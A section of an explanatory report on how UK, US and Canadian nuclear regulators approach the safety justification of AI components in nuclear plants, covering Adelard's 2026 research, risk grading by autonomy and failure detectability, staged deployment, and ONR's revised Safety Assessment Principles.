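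For each gap, the operator then looks for another way to manage the remaining risk. For example, a software standard may demand traceable requirements, which are rarely possible with a trained model. The operator might test how the model fails when readings are missing or contradictory, to understand it better. The operator might also reduce its dependence on the AI by keeping a conventional display of the main plant readings beside the AI's advice, since existing standards fully apply to that display.

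A dutyholder can use a gap analysis to find where evidence is missing, but not to determine how much alternative evidence would be enough. The regulators' annex lists dozens of standards and guides, almost all for conventional systems. The main AI standard listed, ISO/IEC 5338, covers the lifecycle of AI systems and is not specific to nuclear plants.

The NRC has examined its own rules in a similar way. In October 2024 it published a Southwest Research Institute review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The NRC says the review found its framework generally sufficient to accommodate AI, though some areas may need clarification. This is encouraging for companies that feared the rules might exclude AI, but it does not help them prove that a particular AI component is reliable.

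The three regulators considered existing standards for the design and justification of nuclear AI insufficient for high-consequence uses. They also thought the industry was unlikely to agree AI-specific standards soon, because the technology was changing quickly. Regulators were still relying on conventional software practice in 2026. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, which includes ONR and CNSC, stated in *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026) that its existing positions remain applicable to AI. It also cautioned that meeting its common positions is necessary but may not be sufficient. The NRC takes part in the group's meetings but does not endorse the document for its own regulatory use.

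## 2025 and 2026: new research, revised principles and international work

In March 2026 Adelard completed the second phase of research that ONR had announced two years earlier. ONR published the results as ONR-RRR-133, a pair of reports. One explains why AI is difficult to justify at a nuclear site, and the other updates the 2021 route map. ONR's web page *Artificial intelligence (AI)* introduces the reports and presents the route map as a suggested programme of work. Both reports are advice from a contractor rather than ONR policy.

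### Why machine learning weakens the software evidence

ONR expects evidence of sound production and an independent check for nuclear safety software, and both depend on someone being able to write down what the software should do. Developers often choose machine learning because nobody can write this down. They can train a model to find people in camera images, for instance, but cannot list the right answer for every possible image. Adelard concludes that the training data becomes the specification. If the training images show only people standing, the model may overlook someone lying injured on the floor, even though it has learned what the data specified.

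The production evidence is weaker because training produces a large set of numerical weights, and reviewers cannot match these to requirements or remove a single error in isolation. Adelard still expects developers to keep strict control of their data and software versions, but such control is weaker evidence about the finished model than it would be about ordinary code.

The consultants suggest treating a model's failures as random for practical purposes, even though a fixed model usually fails the same way each time it receives the same input. Engineers have established methods for random failures, but many of them trace a system failure to a particular part, which nobody can do reliably inside a trained model.

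The independent team also has fewer tools. It can use static analysis, which examines code without running it, to prove that the program running the model will not crash. This does not show that the model's answers are right, so the team has to rely on testing to check them.

Testers of conventional software concentrate on boundaries. If a trip system should act at 300°C, they test it at 299°C and 301°C and infer the rest, because they know the code makes a single comparison. They may not know where a trained model's boundaries are, and Adelard notes that such models have failed far from any boundary a tester would expect. Tests for these models are also slow to prepare, because a person usually has to decide the right answer for each one.

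A model can pass its tests for the wrong reason. Adelard describes a medical model that learns to recognise a hospital's name on an X-ray because most of the positive examples came from that hospital. Test images from the same hospital would not expose the mistake.

Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently achieve the same reliability as conventional software, and that the obstacles are effectively insurmountable for all but the simplest applications. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that a dutyholder cannot demonstrate such reliability, since a particular model might be very reliable without anyone being able to prove it. The distinction makes little difference to a safety case, because ONR judges what the dutyholder can show.

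### The AI-modulated system

Since the safety argument cannot rest on the AI component, Adelard advises dutyholders to justify what it calls the AI-modulated system, meaning all the people, equipment and organisation whose behaviour the AI influences. For a model that predicts pump failures, this would include the vibration sensors, the staff who labelled the training data, any cloud service that runs the model, the engineer who reads its warnings and the procedure the engineer follows. Adelard avoided the more common term "AI-enabled" because it implies a benefit before anyone has demonstrated one.

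A dutyholder can make three kinds of argument for such a system, and will often combine them:

- The plant can tolerate the AI's failures. The dutyholder shows that every possible output is safe, usually because physical or conventional limits restrict the outputs.
- Something else prevents the harm. A guard, a monitor or a person detects the failure and brings the plant to a safe state.
- The AI removes more risk than it adds. The dutyholder accepts some remaining risk because the alternatives are worse.

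The tolerance argument is the simplest, but it does not show that the AI is worth having. As Adelard points out, a random number generator would also be safe if every permitted output were safe. The dutyholder must still show that the AI does the job better than a conventional component.

To support the prevention argument, engineers can monitor the AI's inputs, internal state or outputs. Monitoring the inputs is difficult because the dutyholder has to recognise conditions that the training data did not cover. Adelard advises against relying heavily on current methods for this, so the search for dependable warning signals that it described in 2021 is unfinished. It also warns that the confidence score many models produce is not a probability, and that engineers should not use it in reliability calculations.

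The third argument depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose a worker receives a radiation dose of 1 millisievert doing a job, and a robot that could replace the worker breaks down one time in ten. If someone receives 4 millisieverts retrieving the robot, the average dose per job falls to 0.4 millisieverts. If the retrieval dose is 15 millisieverts, the average rises to 1.5, and the robot has made the work more dangerous.

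### How the route map grades risk

The joint paper's four regions combine two levels of autonomy with two levels of consequence. Adelard built on this model and kept its own categories compatible with it, in case ONR wants to base its requirements on the regions. It divides autonomy into four levels:

- Information (low risk). The AI retrieves or displays information, and people interpret it.
- Advice (low risk). The AI suggests an action, which a person must accept.
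- Limited control (medium risk). The AI takes simple actions within a narrow scope, such as adjusting one valve.
- Full autonomy (high risk). The AI plans and carries out sequences of actions across several systems.

Information and advice correspond to regions one and three, and the two levels of control to regions two and four. The risk grades are relative, so a tool that only gives information could still be dangerous if it misled operators during a critical decision. Advice is harder to check than information, since an operator can look up a pressure reading elsewhere but may have no way to examine the reasons for a recommendation. Adelard recommends trying methods of justification on systems up to limited control before attempting full autonomy.

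The larger addition is detectability. A failure is detectable if a conventional monitor or a person would probably notice it when it happened or soon afterwards. For example, an AI system that reports an impossible pressure fails detectably, while one that reports a believable but wrong pressure may go unnoticed until other equipment is affected. Adelard combines this with the consequence of failure as follows:

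| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact (safety-related) | Significant impact (safety-critical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detectable | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failures undetectable | Low | Medium | High |

This refinement is useful because two systems in the same region can need very different protection. But a dutyholder can't decide whether an AI system's failures are detectable without knowing how it might fail, and Adelard doubts that anyone can list all the failures of a complex model. A cautious dutyholder would assume that failures are undetectable unless it could restrict the outputs or check each one.

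The table also leaves out how often failures happen, because Adelard considers this too hard to estimate. The consultants also no longer favour sorting systems into discrete levels by how hard they are to justify, like the four levels they illustrated in 2021. They now think the difficulty depends too much on the type of model, and that research may make today's hard cases easier.

### Four stages of deployment

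Adelard proposes that the industry introduce AI in four stages, starting with simple and less critical systems. Research for all four can proceed at the same time.

| Stage | Systems covered | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Minimal safety risk | The AI performs no safety function, or cannot interfere with one | Maintenance prediction; grouping of alarms; chat assistant for operators or designers |
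| 2. Safety-related risk that the wider system can contain | Guards and monitors can catch failures with high confidence | AI control within hard limits; AI trip function with a conventional backup |
| 3. Safety-related risk that is hard to contain | Monitoring is incomplete, but the consequences are tolerable | Autonomous system with a safe state, in which a simpler model can veto the main one |
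| 4. Constrained safety-critical use | Failure could be serious, but the dutyholder can show that the use is ALARP | None given; one possible restriction is to forbid full autonomy without effective human supervision |

Maintenance prediction belongs in the first stage only if the dutyholder can demonstrate non-interference, meaning that the AI's failures cannot affect safety functions. This would be difficult for the joint paper's turbine tool, whose maintenance cuts lead to more reactor trips. The dutyholder would have to trace how the AI's advice affects the maintenance schedule and the condition of the turbine, as well as show that no cable or data link joins the tool to the reactor's protection system.

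Plant staff might also be slow to notice the harm. If demands on the protection system average one a year, three or more will happen by chance in about one year in twelve. One such year after the AI's introduction would therefore be weak evidence of harm, even if the true rate had tripled. On Adelard's own table, the turbine tool looks more like a system with a minor safety impact and undetectable failures, which is medium risk.

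Adelard recognises the general problem, warning that a non-safety AI which fails often may put stress on other systems. It classes maintenance prediction as advice that people should review. Its example is a tool that replaces parts early to prevent breakdowns, which is safer than one that looks for maintenance tasks to cut. A dutyholder could probably keep such a tool in the first stage by letting it add maintenance but never remove any.

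### Are more capable models easier to verify?

The consultants at Adelard are sceptical about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They describe the models' output as a statistical continuation of text and argue that the models typically lack a proper understanding of the system under discussion. They had begun drafting the report by April 2025, and their opinion may not hold for newer models.

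Their argument about verification does not depend on that opinion. They contend that the more an AI system can do, the harder it is to be confident in it, because engineers have more possible behaviours to consider and find it harder to trace an error to its cause. An assistant that answers any question about a plant can be wrong in far more ways than a model that only classifies welds as sound or defective, which can be wrong in just two.

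Greater capability helps if it makes a model more reliable at a fixed task. Demonstrating a failure rate of one in 10,000 demands takes about 46,000 tests. A model that fails at exactly that rate has only a 1% chance of passing them all, while one that fails once in a million demands has a chance of about 95%. The developer has to run the same number of tests in either case.

Better models may also make mistakes that are harder to notice. If a model makes only rare, plausible errors, its failures move from the detectable row of Adelard's table to the undetectable row, and the risk of a safety-critical use rises from medium to high. Some models now write out their reasoning, which might help a reviewer, but Adelard questions whether this text shows why the model gave an answer or only makes the answer easier to trace.

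An AI system's capability is most valuable where a conventional method can check the result before anyone uses it. For example, an AI system might propose 1,000 designs for a component, and engineers could analyse them and reject 999. The high failure rate would not matter if the analysis was sound. A more capable model could find a better design, and the engineers could check it in the same way.

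### A timetable that has slipped

Adelard judged in March 2026 that the nuclear industry was still "in the early stages of Phase 1". Under the 2021 timetable, the first phase was to take one to two years, so it should have ended by about mid-2023. The second was to end by mid-2026. In the updated map, the second phase includes revising the SAPs and guidance, and accepting the first AI systems for uses that need only modest reliability. Critical systems, such as AI in control rooms, come in the third phase.

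The updated map keeps the same phase lengths. If they are counted from March 2026, the second phase could last until 2031 and the third until 2036. Adelard says the pace will depend on the industry's appetite for AI and the speed of research. It still recommends surveying companies about the uses they want, which suggests that demand is poorly understood. It lists slow regulatory change and a lack of documented good practice among the possible obstacles in the first phase.

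### The revised SAPs

ONR has been rewriting the SAPs. In September 2025 it planned to consult in spring 2026 and publish that summer (ONR, 2025). The consultation ran from 27 July to 18 September 2026, and ONR aimed to publish the final version in December. It had not appeared by 5 December. ONR also intends to update the part on risk levels once it receives the findings of a government expert panel on tolerable nuclear risk, and it is open to a further revision.

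Draft principle SC.3 covers the use of AI to write safety cases. ONR would expect the owner of a safety case to check that any AI-generated material suits its purpose, and to tell readers where AI has substantially influenced the content or analysis. The rule is sensible, but it does not help a dutyholder justify an AI system in a plant.

A draft change to principle EHF.2 may help more because it leaves more room for human supervision. Adelard warned in 2021 that the existing version, which favours minimising dependence on people, could discourage human supervision of AI. Under ONR's draft, designers should consider whether people need to monitor automated functions and take over after a failure, and allow for the time and information those people need to understand the situation. Designers should still minimise the need for people to act quickly.

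ONR (2026), the consultation document, also replaces the term "computer-based safety systems" with "programmable safety systems". ONR's explanation for the change mentions software and chips with configurable logic, but not trained models. Its summary of the main changes does not include a principle on training data, although Adelard recommended additions on data in the route map.

ONR used AI, with human oversight, to help draft the new principles in an effort to make them shorter and clearer. This is a low-risk use because specialists can compare each revised principle with the old one before inspectors rely on it. ONR disclosed the use of AI in the consultation document but did not identify the tool or the passages it influenced. A dutyholder that disclosed as little about a safety case might struggle to satisfy SC.3.

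### What became of the 2024 promises

ONR published the joint paper with the NRC and CNSC, as it had promised. It also published the second phase of Adelard's research, but the two reports focus on safety and contain much less on physical and cyber security, which ONR had said the work would cover.

ONR ran another sandbox and found that good practice for AI was still emerging. ONR says that the resulting report is not a formal regulatory position and that an independent regulatory team would assess any real application, so the companies that took part gained advice but no approval.

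Adelard's March 2026 summary of regulatory activity lists no joint publication by the three regulators since their 2024 paper, though they still meet through the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software. ONR has also benchmarked the draft SAPs against International Atomic Energy Agency standards, but this was a general exercise rather than one about AI.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether ONR trained its inspectors or strengthened its specialist AI team as promised. Its most important commitment was to produce new guidance for inspectors on regulating AI by April 2025, and it appears to have missed that deadline. Almost a year later, Adelard still cited the December 2023 guide to computer-based systems and listed updated guidance as future work. ONR's web page on AI has the two Adelard reports but no guide for inspectors. ONR may have given its staff internal advice, but a dutyholder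 preparing a safety case could not use it to find out what evidence an inspector will expect.
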